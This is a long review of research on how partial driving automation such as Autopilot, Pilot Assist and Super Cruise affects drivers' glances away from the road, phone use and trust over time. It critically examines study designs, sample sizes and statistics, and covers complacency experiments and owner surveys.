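| Road and speed | Manual | ACC only | ACC and lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, up to 50 km/h | 37% | 48% | 61% |
| Straight, 50–100 km/h | 29% | 58% | 65% |
| Straight, over 100 km/h | 25% | 54% | 52% |
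| Curved, over 100 km/h | 9% | 26% | 65% |

Manual drivers were less likely to take a long glance away from the road at high speed, and they took almost none on fast curves. But at the same speed on the same type of road, long glances were still far more common with both features on. Drivers' preference for easy roads, as defined by speed and curves, therefore cannot explain the whole difference. Heavy traffic, rain and darkness could still explain some of it.

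On fast curves, drivers using only adaptive cruise control, who still had to steer, took far fewer long glances away from the road than those who also used lane centering. On straight roads, the two groups hardly differed. Lane centering seems to free drivers to look away mainly where steering would otherwise require them to watch the road. The percentages for fast curves are uncertain because some of the rarer combinations in the data contain only 30 to 50 spells.

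The Mercedes study has other limitations. Because of privacy rules, the researchers couldn't tell drivers apart, so if the people who use automation most also take the longest glances, the model would overstate the automation's effect. The drivers were company employees with special licenses for prototypes, who may trust the systems more than most people do. The odds that a spell of screen use involved the map were also 2.3 times as high with both features on. Maps take longer to read than buttons, so part of the increase in glance length may come from the choice of task.

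### Designs that reduce the problem

One way to make the comparison fairer is to match segments of manual and automated driving from the same people at similar times and on similar roads, as Anderson and colleagues did. When they left out segments in which the car had slowed almost to a stop, the difference in the longest glance between manual and automated driving shrank from 0.67 to 0.45 seconds. About a third of the apparent effect therefore came from moments when looking away was nearly harmless.

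Noble and colleagues (2021) compared periods with the automation on and off for 19 people from the same pool of Virginia drivers. Vasta and Biondi report that with the automation on, these drivers looked away from the road more often and for more time in total, and that their longest glance away was longer but their average glance was not. Because of the shared pool, the two studies are not fully independent confirmations.

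The MIT group compared the moments before and after drivers switched between automated and manual driving, which keeps the driver, the weather and nearly all of the road the same. Drivers still choose when to switch, which biases the comparison, but less than differences between roads would.

The strongest way to control for drivers' preference for using automation on easy roads is to have the experimenter decide when it is on. Biondi and Jajo did this in their Ontario study, and drivers still looked away about twice as long with Autopilot. A preference for easy roads therefore can't explain the result, although a scheduled drive leaves out the ordinary reasons people use the system. Another on-road experiment, included in Vasta and Biondi's review, found no difference in glance patterns between ten people who drove with automation for an hour and ten who drove manually for an hour, but with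 groups that small, only a very large difference would have stood out.

Simulator results are just as mixed, and some experiments found no change in how much people looked at the road. But when Vasta and Biondi pooled the studies, drivers were more likely to look away under partial automation. The on-road studies agree most on the longest glances and the total time spent looking away, and least on the average glance. A typical glance away from the road probably lengthens by about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which might matter little by itself. The increase in long glances matters more, because a driver can miss the start of a hazard entirely during one.

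### How long is too long when the car is steering?

The two-second threshold is based on manual driving. CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) objected to headlines that treated every look away as inattention, and quoted the MIT researchers' caution that looking off-road does not automatically mean a driver is distracted. The researchers add that nobody knows how much attention a driver using automation needs to be as safe as one in a conventional car.

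Ebel and colleagues argue that regulators should adjust the fixed limits on glances to the level of automation and the difficulty of the road. Their argument assumes that drivers were equally safe in all conditions, which they cannot test with their data. Lane centering removes one danger of a long glance, because it keeps the car from drifting while the driver reads the screen. But if the system fails to detect a stopped vehicle, a car traveling at 70 mph still gets 63 meters closer to it in two seconds. A looser limit would be safe only in a car that handles such hazards reliably without the driver.

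## Do drivers use phones and do other tasks more, and does this grow over weeks of use?

Owners of partially automated cars seem to do more tasks that occupy their hands and eyes, such as browsing on their phones, when the system is on. People new to the systems often do no more of these tasks than when they drive manually, at least at first. It is much less certain that they start doing more as the weeks pass. A trial by IIHS and MIT found a threefold rise within a month, but it had only about 15 minutes of highway video per driver with the automation on.

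### Owners filmed for a year

From late 2016 to mid-2018, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute filmed people around Washington, DC, driving their own cars for about a year each. Two teams used the footage to study secondary tasks.

Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, compared 148 samples of driving from 19 of these owners, some with the automation on and some with it available but switched off. With it on, the owners looked away for longer and were more likely to be browsing on their phones. But there were only about eight samples per driver on average, and browsing is only one of many secondary tasks, so two or three heavy phone users could account for the browsing result. Noble (2020), in *Behavioral Adaptation to Driving Automation Systems*, notes that the owners also tended to switch the systems on where the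 road suited them, so easier roads could explain some of the difference, as in the glance studies.

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) studied 30 owners from the same pool for *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a report for the AAA Foundation. They took 200 ten-second clips in which the car was controlling its speed and helping with the steering. They matched each to a clip of the same driver with both features available but off, at a similar speed and time of day. No two clips came from the same trip.

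Drivers were doing a secondary task in 58% of the clips with both features on and 47% with them off (odds ratio 1.54, interval 1.03 to 2.30). For tasks that use the eyes or hands, the odds ratio was 1.81 (1.20 to 2.74). Tasks that need both eyes and hands, such as texting, appeared in 32% of the automated clips and 24% of the manual ones.

This comparison is fairer than most because it was matched for speed and time of day, though not for road type or traffic. The sample is small for a study of this scale, with 400 clips totaling 67 minutes, while the owners drove for 12,619 hours. The two teams drew on the same pool of owners, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single study would be.

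Many of these cars did not have partial automation in the strict sense, since only the 12 Teslas were known to have lane centering. Several of the other 18 cars had lane-keeping assist, which steers a car back when it drifts over a line but otherwise leaves steering to the driver. Among the Tesla owners alone, Dunn and colleagues found no particular difference in secondary tasks between driving with the automation on and off. Of the Tesla owners' glances at things unrelated to driving, 9.3% lasted over two seconds, compared with 6.7% for the whole sample. Twelve drivers are too few to show that lane centering has no effect on secondary tasks, but the 1.8-fold increase in the odds is still weaker evidence about Level 2 cars than it first appears.

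### Newcomers in borrowed cars

Dunn and colleagues also analyzed 120 commuters who each borrowed a Tesla, Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes or Volvo for four weeks. Most had little or no experience of driving automation. Their results went the other way. They were doing a secondary task in 60% of clips with both features on and 69% with neither on. (The owners' percentages are not comparable, because the newcomers' clips lasted 15 seconds, which gives a task more time to appear.)

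The table gives the odds of drivers doing a secondary task with both features on, relative to driving with both off. The newcomers' figures are the inverse of the published ratios, so that they use the same baseline as the owners'.

| Type of task | Owners | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Any secondary task | 1.54 (1.03–2.30) | 0.72 (0.61–0.86) |
| Uses the eyes or hands | 1.81 (1.20–2.74) | No reliable difference |
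| Mainly mental, such as talking | No reliable difference | 0.66 (0.56–0.79) |

The newcomers held back largely by talking less to passengers and on hands-free calls while the car was steering, perhaps because they were concentrating on an unfamiliar system. They handled phones and other objects about as much when the car was steering as when they steered themselves.

To explain the contrast, Dunn and colleagues propose that drivers pass through three phases. In the first, a "novelty" phase lasting at least several weeks, they test the system and don't fully trust it. In the second, they understand it well enough to start relying on it too much. In the third, as experienced users, they may become inattentive or drowsy because they have so little to do.

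This is a reasonable hypothesis, but comparing owners with newcomers can't test it, because the groups differed in much more than experience. The owners had chosen to buy cars with these features and said they trusted them. The newcomers had about an hour and a half of training in how the maker intended the system to work, needed a good driving record to take part, and were driving someone else's car.

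The study's own figures give the hypothesis mixed support. Five of the 30 owners had had their cars for less than three months when filming began. Excluding them raised the odds ratio for tasks using the eyes or hands from 1.8 to about 2, a tiny change in the direction the three phases predict. But drowsiness was less common among owners than newcomers, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Coders counted a driver as drowsy if the eyes were closed for more than 12% of the usable frames in a minute, which was true of 0.6% of the owners' samples and 5.4% of the newcomers' samples with both features on.

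Pooling the newcomers' four weeks of data may also hide changes over that time. Noble's dissertation, which used the same loaned-car study, found signs that drivers' glances away from the road shifted as they gained experience with the automation. *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, by Antin, Klauer and colleagues at Virginia Tech, compared 82 of the newcomers, aged 25 to 54, with 14 people in their seventies who borrowed similar cars for six weeks. In the first three hours of use, the older drivers were less likely to do secondary tasks with the automation on. The two groups did high-risk tasks equally often.

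The older drivers used the automation for no more than three hours in the six weeks, too little for the researchers to measure any change over time. Antin and colleagues suggest that drivers may take months to adapt, since many people use these systems only on occasional long trips. If so, a four-week loan would end before drivers had adapted.

### The Volvo trials

IIHS and MIT lent cars to people around Boston for four weeks to study how their habits formed. Ten of them drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. Disengagement meant handling a phone or the car's controls, or taking both hands off the wheel.

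The researchers later found errors in how coders had marked the Volvo footage. After they recoded all of it, the increase was larger. They also dropped ten drivers of a Range Rover with ACC, whose footage had not gone through the same checks. According to the correction, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

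The figure of 17 probably belongs to a different comparison. In a later analysis of the same ten people, the odds of driving with both hands off while using Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving and 9.55 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Hands-off driving was still uncommon, rising from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%.

That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025), added two more groups who had borrowed the same cars. Volvo's dealers had updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the 29 drivers by the version they had used. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them, and group C after both.

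Coders marked what the drivers were doing on highways at more than 25 mph. "Combined visual-manual activity" covers phones, the car's screen and controls, eating, grooming, reading, and reaching for things. The next table gives the share of driving time spent on these activities and the hours of Pilot Assist driving used to calculate each share.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
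|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% of 1.6 h | 7.4% of 2.4 h | 31.8% of 18.0 h |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% of 1.0 h | 24.7% of 0.6 h | 33.7% of 7.9 h |
| Manual, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Manual, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Odds ratio for Pilot Assist, later against earlier | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |

The share of time more than tripled in groups A and B and hardly changed in group C. Only group B's rise was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that groups A and B behaved differently, since group A's interval just includes 1 and group B's just excludes it. A simple pooling of their two ratios gives about 3.8, with an interval from 1.5 to 9.2, so a rise is likely in these two groups but its size is very uncertain.

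Even that interval is probably too narrow. The model accounts for repeated observations of the same people, but such models usually need several dozen people to give reliable intervals, and each group had ten at most.

#### How little driving lies behind the rise

The researchers coded 2.6 hours of Pilot Assist driving over the month for Group A's ten drivers, or about 16 minutes each. Drivers in Group B averaged 18 minutes. Both groups may have used the system more, because the researchers left out video from other roads and poorly lit video. Still, the phrase "after a month of using Pilot Assist" suggests far more experience than the footage contains.

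The percentage of Pilot Assist time that group B spent on visual-manual tasks tripled, but the time itself fell from about 11 minutes in the first two weeks to about nine in the last two. The percentage rose because the group had nearly stopped using the system. Perhaps the people who kept using it were the ones who liked to do other things at the wheel, or drivers may have saved it for moments when they wanted their hands free. Neither explanation would mean that an individual driver had gradually become complacent.

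A few long episodes also have a large effect on so short a record. Group B's visual-manual episodes with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks lasted 20 seconds on average, so the nine minutes contain roughly 26 episodes. The standard deviation was 56 seconds, which is possible only if at least one episode lasted nearly three minutes, about a third of the total.

#### Caution wearing off

In the first two weeks, groups A and B did fewer visual-manual tasks with Pilot Assist than when they drove manually, which resembles the restraint of the Virginia newcomers. By the last two weeks, group A was at 18.8% with Pilot Assist and 16.8% without it, not a significant difference. These drivers had relaxed to roughly their ordinary habits. They also became more distracted when driving manually over the month, as the Utah commuters did, so part of the change probably came from getting used to a borrowed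 car with cameras in it.

In the last two weeks, Group B's odds of doing a visual-manual task were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (2.0 to 5.5). Of the three groups, Group B best supports the idea that distraction grows beyond its level in manual driving, but it also has the least driving data.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups in the trial did distracting activities more often with Pilot Assist than without it. When the results for the whole month are weighted by hours of driving, this is true only of group C, which did them about 32% of the time with Pilot Assist and 17% without it. The figures were about 11% and 14% for group A, and about 11% and 12% for group B.

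#### Which tasks increased

"Distraction" covers very different behavior in the three groups, and phones account for less of the rise than the publicity suggests.

In group B, all of the increase came from eating, grooming and reaching for things, which rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of Pilot Assist time. Use of phones and the car's controls fell from 6.7% to 1.3%, and in the last two weeks nobody texted or otherwise manipulated a phone with Pilot Assist on.

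Group A manipulated phones for 6.3% of the time they used Pilot Assist in the last two weeks, up from 1.3% in the first two. This is the most worrying of the increases, since texting and dialing raise crash risk in manual driving. But at the reported average episode lengths, it amounts to about seven episodes in the last two weeks and two in the first two. The odds ratio is 6.57, with an interval from 0.04 to 1,065, which is too wide to show whether phone manipulation increased or decreased. There is firmer evidence that, in the last two weeks, the group manipulated phones more with Pilot Assist than in manual driving (odds ratio 3.35, interval 1.54 to 7.28).

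Group C's drivers spent about a quarter of their Pilot Assist time on phones and the car's controls but manipulated a phone for less than 1% of it. They were probably just holding a phone for most of the rest of that quarter. Over all their driving, they had a phone in hand 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B. They also spent 9.4% of their time on hands-free calls, so some of them may have been holding the phone while talking on its speaker. Dunn and colleagues class holding a phone as a manual task, since it doesn't require the driver to look away. If group C's drivers were mostly just holding their phones, the group's 32% overstates how long they had their eyes off the road.

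With ACC alone, the changes over the month were smaller and less consistent. In all three groups, eating, grooming and similar tasks rose, while use of phones and the car's controls fell or stayed about the same.

### Why one group multitasked from the start

Group C's drivers spent nearly a third of their Pilot Assist time on visual-manual tasks in the first two weeks, more than four times the share in groups A and B. The share then stayed about the same. This pattern does not fit growing complacency, and three things besides chance could explain it.

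After the 2017 update, Pilot Assist kept steering through tunnels, curves and highway exits where it had previously dropped out. Drivers may pay less attention when the system rarely stops steering, but group B also had this update, and its drivers began cautiously. The 2018 update, which only group C had, made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent, with a red icon and repeated tones. That seems unlikely to encourage eating or phone use. Volvo told the researchers that the update was meant to shorten spells of hands-off driving, and it may have done so. By the end of the month, these spells lasted about four seconds in group C and 11 in group A.

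The groups received different training. Groups A and B learned about Pilot Assist largely from Volvo's scripts, which stressed where it works and what it can't do, then tried it with a researcher in the car. Group C heard more about the benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the system before they drove. People who have just heard a system praised may well trust it sooner. Noble's dissertation provides some evidence against this explanation. In a test-track experiment, different kinds of training made little difference to what drivers knew and none to their behavior or attitudes, while time spent with the automation mattered a lot.

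The researchers changed their recruitment for group C to people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week. Drivers in group C used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours each in the first two weeks, compared with about ten minutes in group A and 14 in group B. If habits change with hours of use rather than with weeks since first use, group C's drivers may have been cautious only for the first few days, which a two-week average would hide. Splitting group C's first two weeks into single days or trips would be a simple way to check.

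Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, lean toward this last explanation. They suggest that long experience of the highways where the system works well may make people multitask sooner. This is the most plausible of the three explanations, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Virginia newcomers averaged nearly ten hours each with both features on, several times more than group C, and still handled phones and other objects no more than in manual driving.

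Group C's nine drivers may also simply have been more inclined to use their phones. They did visual-manual tasks more often than the other groups in nearly every mode. In the last two weeks, their raw percentages imply an odds ratio of about 2.2 for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving. The researchers' model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same drivers, gives 1.34 (0.69 to 2.59). This difference suggests that the group's heaviest users of Pilot Assist were also its most distracted drivers in any mode. A single person can strongly affect the results of such a small group. In the last two weeks, one driver who liked to steer with a leg accounted for 87% of the group's hands-off driving with ACC.

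Ian Reagan, who led the study, told IIHS that the team could not say for sure that the software had caused the differences between the groups. The team also could not be sure that training or exposure had caused them, because software, training and exposure all changed together. An experiment could separate their effects by randomly assigning the training, or by lending the same cars to heavy and light highway users at the same time.

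Other trials have not settled which pattern is more common. In a month-long study by IIHS and MIT, drivers new to Teslas did more secondary tasks around the car's attention reminders over time, but the researchers coded only those moments. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, another Virginia Tech study of ordinary driving, found some apparent misuse but concluded that excessive misuse may be less common than people had expected. It left a precise definition of misuse to later work, so its conclusion is hard to compare with the others.

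### Do drivers switch the automation on in order to multitask?

Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may turn the system on because they already plan to pick up a phone. They add that if drivers are going to use one anyway, the safest time is probably when the car is steering and keeping its distance from the car ahead.

If drivers save their texting for when the automation is on, the owners' odds ratios may not show whether the automation makes them text more. Suppose a driver sends two texts on every trip to work. Before buying the car, the driver sends them at quiet moments, and afterward waits until the automation is on. A researcher would find much more texting with the automation on than off, although the driver texts as often as before. The researcher could find a similar odds ratio if the automation instead led the driver to send six texts per trip, which would be an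 increase caused by the car.

Researchers can't distinguish these drivers by comparing clips recorded with the system on and off. They could instead compare a person's total phone use on whole days with and without automation available, as the Utah study's design allows. They could also check whether the phone is already out in the minute before the driver switches the system on.

The AAA Foundation and Virginia Tech plan to test whether drivers turn on partial automation when they are about to do something distracting or are becoming sleepy, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025). They have recordings of more than 230 people driving cars with partial automation for up to 18 months each. They will also compare drivers' secondary tasks and drowsiness when the system is on and when it is available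 but off.

The study has nearly eight times as many drivers as the earlier sample of owners, and its cars are newer, many with refined software and driver monitoring. Following the same people for up to 18 months would also show whether their habits change. Studies that lend people cars for four weeks are too short to establish this. The foundation described the project in June 2025 and had posted no results by late July 2026.

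## Why does attention fall as the automation proves reliable?

Drivers watch a reliable system less, partly because they learn, correctly, that most of their watching makes no difference. But that experience is a poor guide to the rare moments when watching does matter. Psychologists use "complacency" to mean monitoring a system less than its actual failure rate warrants, which is harder to establish than that people look away.

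### The 1993 complacency experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised the computer as it looked for system malfunctions. When the computer missed a malfunction, the operator had to catch it. The computer's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it caught. For some operators this stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

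After about 20 minutes with the automation, operators were substantially worse at detecting its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

For a second 1993 paper by the same three researchers, people filled in a questionnaire on how readily they trust automation, then monitored a system of constant reliability. High scorers caught 53.4% of the failures and low scorers 18.7%, according to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. Even the better group missed nearly half the failures. Since the more trusting people were the better monitors, a trusting personality does not seem to be the cause of the missed failures.

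The first experiment compared steady automation with changeable automation, not good automation with poor. A probable reason for the result is that people can form a settled opinion of a system that always behaves the same way, and then stop checking it. Operators whose system changed every ten minutes never formed a settled opinion of it. Other work in Lee and See's review fits this explanation. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large, constant one, and people kept using automation with a fault they already knew about.

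Complacency appeared only when operators also had manual tasks, probably because each look at the monitoring display then took attention away from tracking a target and balancing the fuel, where mistakes show at once. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, appears even when people have nothing else to do. In a car, a phone can compete for attention in the same way as the manual tasks, except that the driver chooses to pick it up.

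Parasuraman's group got the same result when they repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots instead of novices, and again when they made the automation's faults infrequent, as they would be in real use. In a 1996 version, operators did the monitoring task themselves for ten minutes, and afterward they were much better at detecting the automation's failures.

### How trust forms

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, and trust does not always determine it. A tired driver may switch on a system he does not much trust, and a driver who trusts the system may still prefer to steer.

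People base their trust in a system on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers meant it for). Owners of partially automated cars see plenty of the system's performance but learn little about its process. A Ford owner may have felt the car brake smoothly behind slower traffic hundreds of times, but the manual leaves out the 65 mph cut-off for responding to stopped vehicles.

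Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Kraus et al. (2019) define calibration the same way in *The more you know* and add that there was little research on how people reach it. Lee and See also ask how finely trust tracks differences in capability. The Ford owner's trust could be right on average but still too coarse, because it doesn't fall when the car ahead is stopped. The Virginia drivers who looked away more while going straight through intersections with the automation on may have had the same problem.

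Trust also reinforces itself. People who trust a system use it more and so see it work more often. They also check it less, so they may miss some of its faults, and their trust can keep growing even though the system occasionally fails. Distrust reinforces itself too, because people who switch to manual control no longer see how the system performs and may not notice when it improves.

Faults lower trust gradually, and it recovers gradually. Lee and Moray, who studied people running a simulated process plant, found that a first-order equation described the change well. A simple version is

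dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is trust, C is the level that the system's current behavior supports, and τ is the time trust takes to close about 63% of the gap between them. With trust modeled this way, the equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. If τ is a few days for a driver and serious faults come months apart, trust will be back near its old level long before the next fault.

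Most of this evidence comes from simulated plants and cockpits. A 1997 study of drivers using an imperfect navigation aid found that its errors reduced their trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident in their own knowledge, than in an unfamiliar one. By analogy, a mistake by the car may make drivers more watchful on their daily commute than on a long trip, where they rely on the car more.

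Studies that followed drivers for weeks have mostly measured attention instead of trust. In *Automated driving experiences, attention, and intentions following extensive on-road usage* (2024), Sanbonmatsu, Crabtree and colleagues followed novices through extensive driving in a Level 2 car. The drivers said that automation made driving more enjoyable and less stressful, and they became less attentive over time while using it. Many of the same researchers ran the Utah commuter study, so the two studies may have followed the same drivers. Growing trust would explain the decline in attention, but so would getting used to the car.

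### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles on average, and that failures are independent and equally likely on every mile. The chance of meeting none in n miles, when failures come every m miles on average, is

P = e^(−n/m)

For the first 1,000 miles this is e^(−1), so about 37% of drivers would finish those miles without seeing the system fail. The next table shows what happens as the system improves. Its last column gives the share of all failures in the first 10,000 miles that are the driver's first.

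| Average miles between failures | No failure in first 1,000 miles | No failure in first 10,000 miles | Failures that are the driver's first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 95% |

With the least reliable system, 90% of failures happen to drivers who have already dealt with at least one, whereas with the most reliable system, 95% happen to drivers who have never seen the car fail and have had up to 10,000 miles to get used to it working.

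Even a driver who reasons perfectly can misjudge how reliable a car is. Say a buyer thinks it equally likely that the car fails on average every 1,000 miles or every 100,000. The better car has a 99% chance of completing its first 1,000 miles without a failure, and the worse car has a 37% chance. After 1,000 miles without a failure, the buyer should therefore be 73% sure of having the better car, and after 5,000 miles, 99% sure. But 37% of people who own the worse car will also complete the first 1,000 miles without a failure and draw the same conclusion.

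More reliable systems can still be safer overall. If failures become ten times rarer and drivers miss half of them instead of a tenth, the number of missed failures per mile still halves. An improvement leads to more missed failures only if the share that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. With a tenfold improvement, that is possible only if drivers had been missing less than a tenth of failures.

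Real failures cluster at roadworks, faded lane markings and stopped vehicles, so a driver who commutes on one highway for a year without trouble learns little about how the system will perform on a different road. Drivers of current cars do get some practice at taking over, because the systems often drop out or need help. But taking back the wheel after a chime prepares them poorly for a failure that comes without a warning.

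### Looking away as a sensible choice

If failures are rare, it may make sense to check for them rarely. The psychologist Neville Moray argued in 2003 that people who miss failures in experiments like the 1993 one may be monitoring optimally, weighing the time each look takes from their other work against the chance that something is wrong. Even an ideal monitor with other work to do will miss some failures. A low detection rate is therefore not enough to establish complacency. Researchers also have to show that people looked less often than they should have.

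*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) presents a computer model of a driver who makes this kind of trade-off while searching a touchscreen. One part of the model drives, a second searches the screen, and a third, the supervisor, determines which task the driver looks at.

1. While the eyes are on the road, the driving part gets a slightly noisy view of the car's position.
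2. While they are on the screen, it has to estimate the position from memory, and the estimate gets less certain with every tenth of a second.
3. Each part continually predicts how much reward it can expect. The prediction for driving falls as uncertainty grows, and the prediction for the search rises as it nears the end.
4. The supervisor sees only these two predictions and moves the eyes to wherever the total will be highest.

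The driving, search and supervisor parts all learned by trial and error. The driving part lost a point for every tenth of a second off the road and was also penalized for straying more than 10 km/h from the speed limit. The search part lost points for time spent and gained them for finishing. The supervisor weighted driving five times as heavily as searching.

In Jokinen and colleagues' model, a simulated driver takes shorter looks at the screen at higher speeds and on curves. With lane centering on, the expected value of driving falls more slowly while the driver looks away, so the looks get longer. Jokinen and colleagues treat this as a model of trust, since the simulated driver has learned that it can tolerate more uncertainty.

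They tuned the model's noise settings on a simulator study in which people searched displays of six or nine items at 60 or 120 km/h. Across the study's eight conditions, the model accounted for 89% of the variation in average glance length and 93% in time per search, but only 53% in lane position. They then applied it, without further tuning, to 27,676 periods of touchscreen use in Mercedes test cars, from the same kind of data that Ebel had used to study long glances. The model reproduced the shorter glances at higher speeds and the longer glances when lane centering was on, with an R² of 0.97.

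That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. It is based on only six averages, for three speed bands with lane centering on and off, and a model that gets their order roughly right will score well. The model's glances were too long with lane centering on and too short with it off, so it exaggerated the effect of the automation. The typical error was 1.7. If that is in seconds, it is longer than an ordinary glance in those cars.

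The simulated road also has no other traffic, so the model's driver can drift out of the lane or go at the wrong speed but can never meet a stopped truck. Lane centering removes most of the danger in the simulation, so looking away for longer is the right response there. Real drivers also looked away for longer, which is only a hint that they were thinking mainly about keeping the car in its lane, since drivers who also worried a little about stopped vehicles might behave much the same way.

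### When a sensible choice is still dangerous

Jokinen and colleagues argue that drivers who have decided to use the screen adapt as well as their limits allow, given their goals and beliefs. The researchers say explicitly that their theory does not make multitasking at the wheel rational or safe. The drivers' goals and beliefs can both be wrong from the point of view of everyone else on the road.

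Suppose a partially automated car needs the driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and a failure that begins while the driver is glancing away costs $100,000 on average, counting the cases that end harmlessly. At 70 mph, the car covers about 0.039 miles during a two-second glance, so the chance that a failure begins in that time is about four in a million. The expected cost of the glance is therefore about 39 cents.

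- A driver who believes that the car fails only once every 100,000 miles puts the cost at 4 cents, and will look at almost anything.
- A driver who knows the true failure rate but ignores the half of the cost that falls on other people puts it at 19 cents, and will take a glance worth 25 cents to him although it costs 39.

Better information would help with the first mistake but not the second. The driver in the San Antonio crash survived, but the man in the stopped Honda died.

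Experience does little to correct either mistake. A driver who reads a message for three seconds and looks up to a clear road learns little about whether the glance was safe, because even reckless glances almost always end without incident. A level of attention that suits an average mile can also be far too low for a particular one. The automation is far more likely to fail on the approach to a lane closure than on the empty highway before it, and a driver who is looking down cannot see the closure coming.

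So rational division of attention and complacency can both explain the decline. Drivers may divide their attention sensibly according to their own estimate of the risk, but still be complacent because that estimate is too low.

### What regular users think is safe

In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 US drivers in 2021, about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot, and ProPILOT Assist, a hands-on system from Nissan and Infiniti. The drivers said which activities they did at least sometimes, and which they thought were safe, with the system on and with it off.

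| System on / system off | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think texting is safe | 60% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 32% / 3% |
| Text at least sometimes | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Think looking away for more than a few seconds is safe | 76% / 9% | 27% / 5% | 36% / 4% |
| Look away that long at least sometimes | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |

Of the Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable letting the car drive without having to watch the road, compared with 42% of the Autopilot users and 12% of the ProPILOT Assist users.

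Misplaced trust explains only part of the behavior. Among Autopilot users, 44% texted with the system on but only 32% thought it safe, so at least 12% texted without believing it was safe. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) quotes a driver who admits to something similar and adds, "I use it too liberally." Correcting such drivers' beliefs about safety would change little, because those beliefs are already correct.

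In the survey, only 25% of Super Cruise users and 23% of ProPILOT Assist users said that their system had ever done something unexpected that forced them to step in suddenly. If all Super Cruise users faced the same risk, the formula above gives an average of about 0.3 such events per person, even though nearly half of them had owned the car for more than two years. The true number is probably higher, because people forget some events and never notice others. Still, most of these drivers had little or no experience of surprise failures.

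About 48% of Autopilot users reported surprises, roughly twice the share of ProPILOT Assist users, but Autopilot users were far more comfortable not watching. Surprises evidently don't reduce a group's confidence by much, although the users who were surprised may not be the ones who were comfortable.

These answers need some caution. Super Cruise works only on mapped highways, so its users were partly comparing easy roads with all their other driving. Even so, 22% of those who were comfortable not watching named low-speed local roads as a suitable place for it. Some Autopilot answers look careless or dishonest. Ten percent said they slept at least sometimes with the system on, and 6% said they did so while driving unassisted. Two thirds of the Tesla owners answered online, while nine in ten of the Cadillac owners answered by phone, which may have affected how frank or careful they were.

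The owners also differed in age, with a quarter of the Tesla owners under 35 compared with 4% of the Cadillac owners. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the systems from differences between the people who buy them. The comparison between driving with the system on and with it off is more reliable, because each person answered for both.

### Names and advertising

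New owners haven't yet seen how a system performs, so their first opinion of it has to come from what others say. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly before they had seen much of what it could do. A product name or an advertisement could have the same effect. First impressions also last. In another study, people who began with an unreliable system still trusted it less after it had improved, and trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell.

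Mueller and colleagues, in their month-long Tesla trial, suggest that names and advertisements may lead some drivers to expect the car to drive itself. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, two thirds said that advertising overstates what these systems can do (Claims Journal, *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds*, 2026). Brembo, a brake maker, paid for the survey, which measured specialists' opinions of advertising, not its effect on drivers. The Volvo trials provide only weak evidence that the sales message matters, because Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the more favorable training from the other changes.

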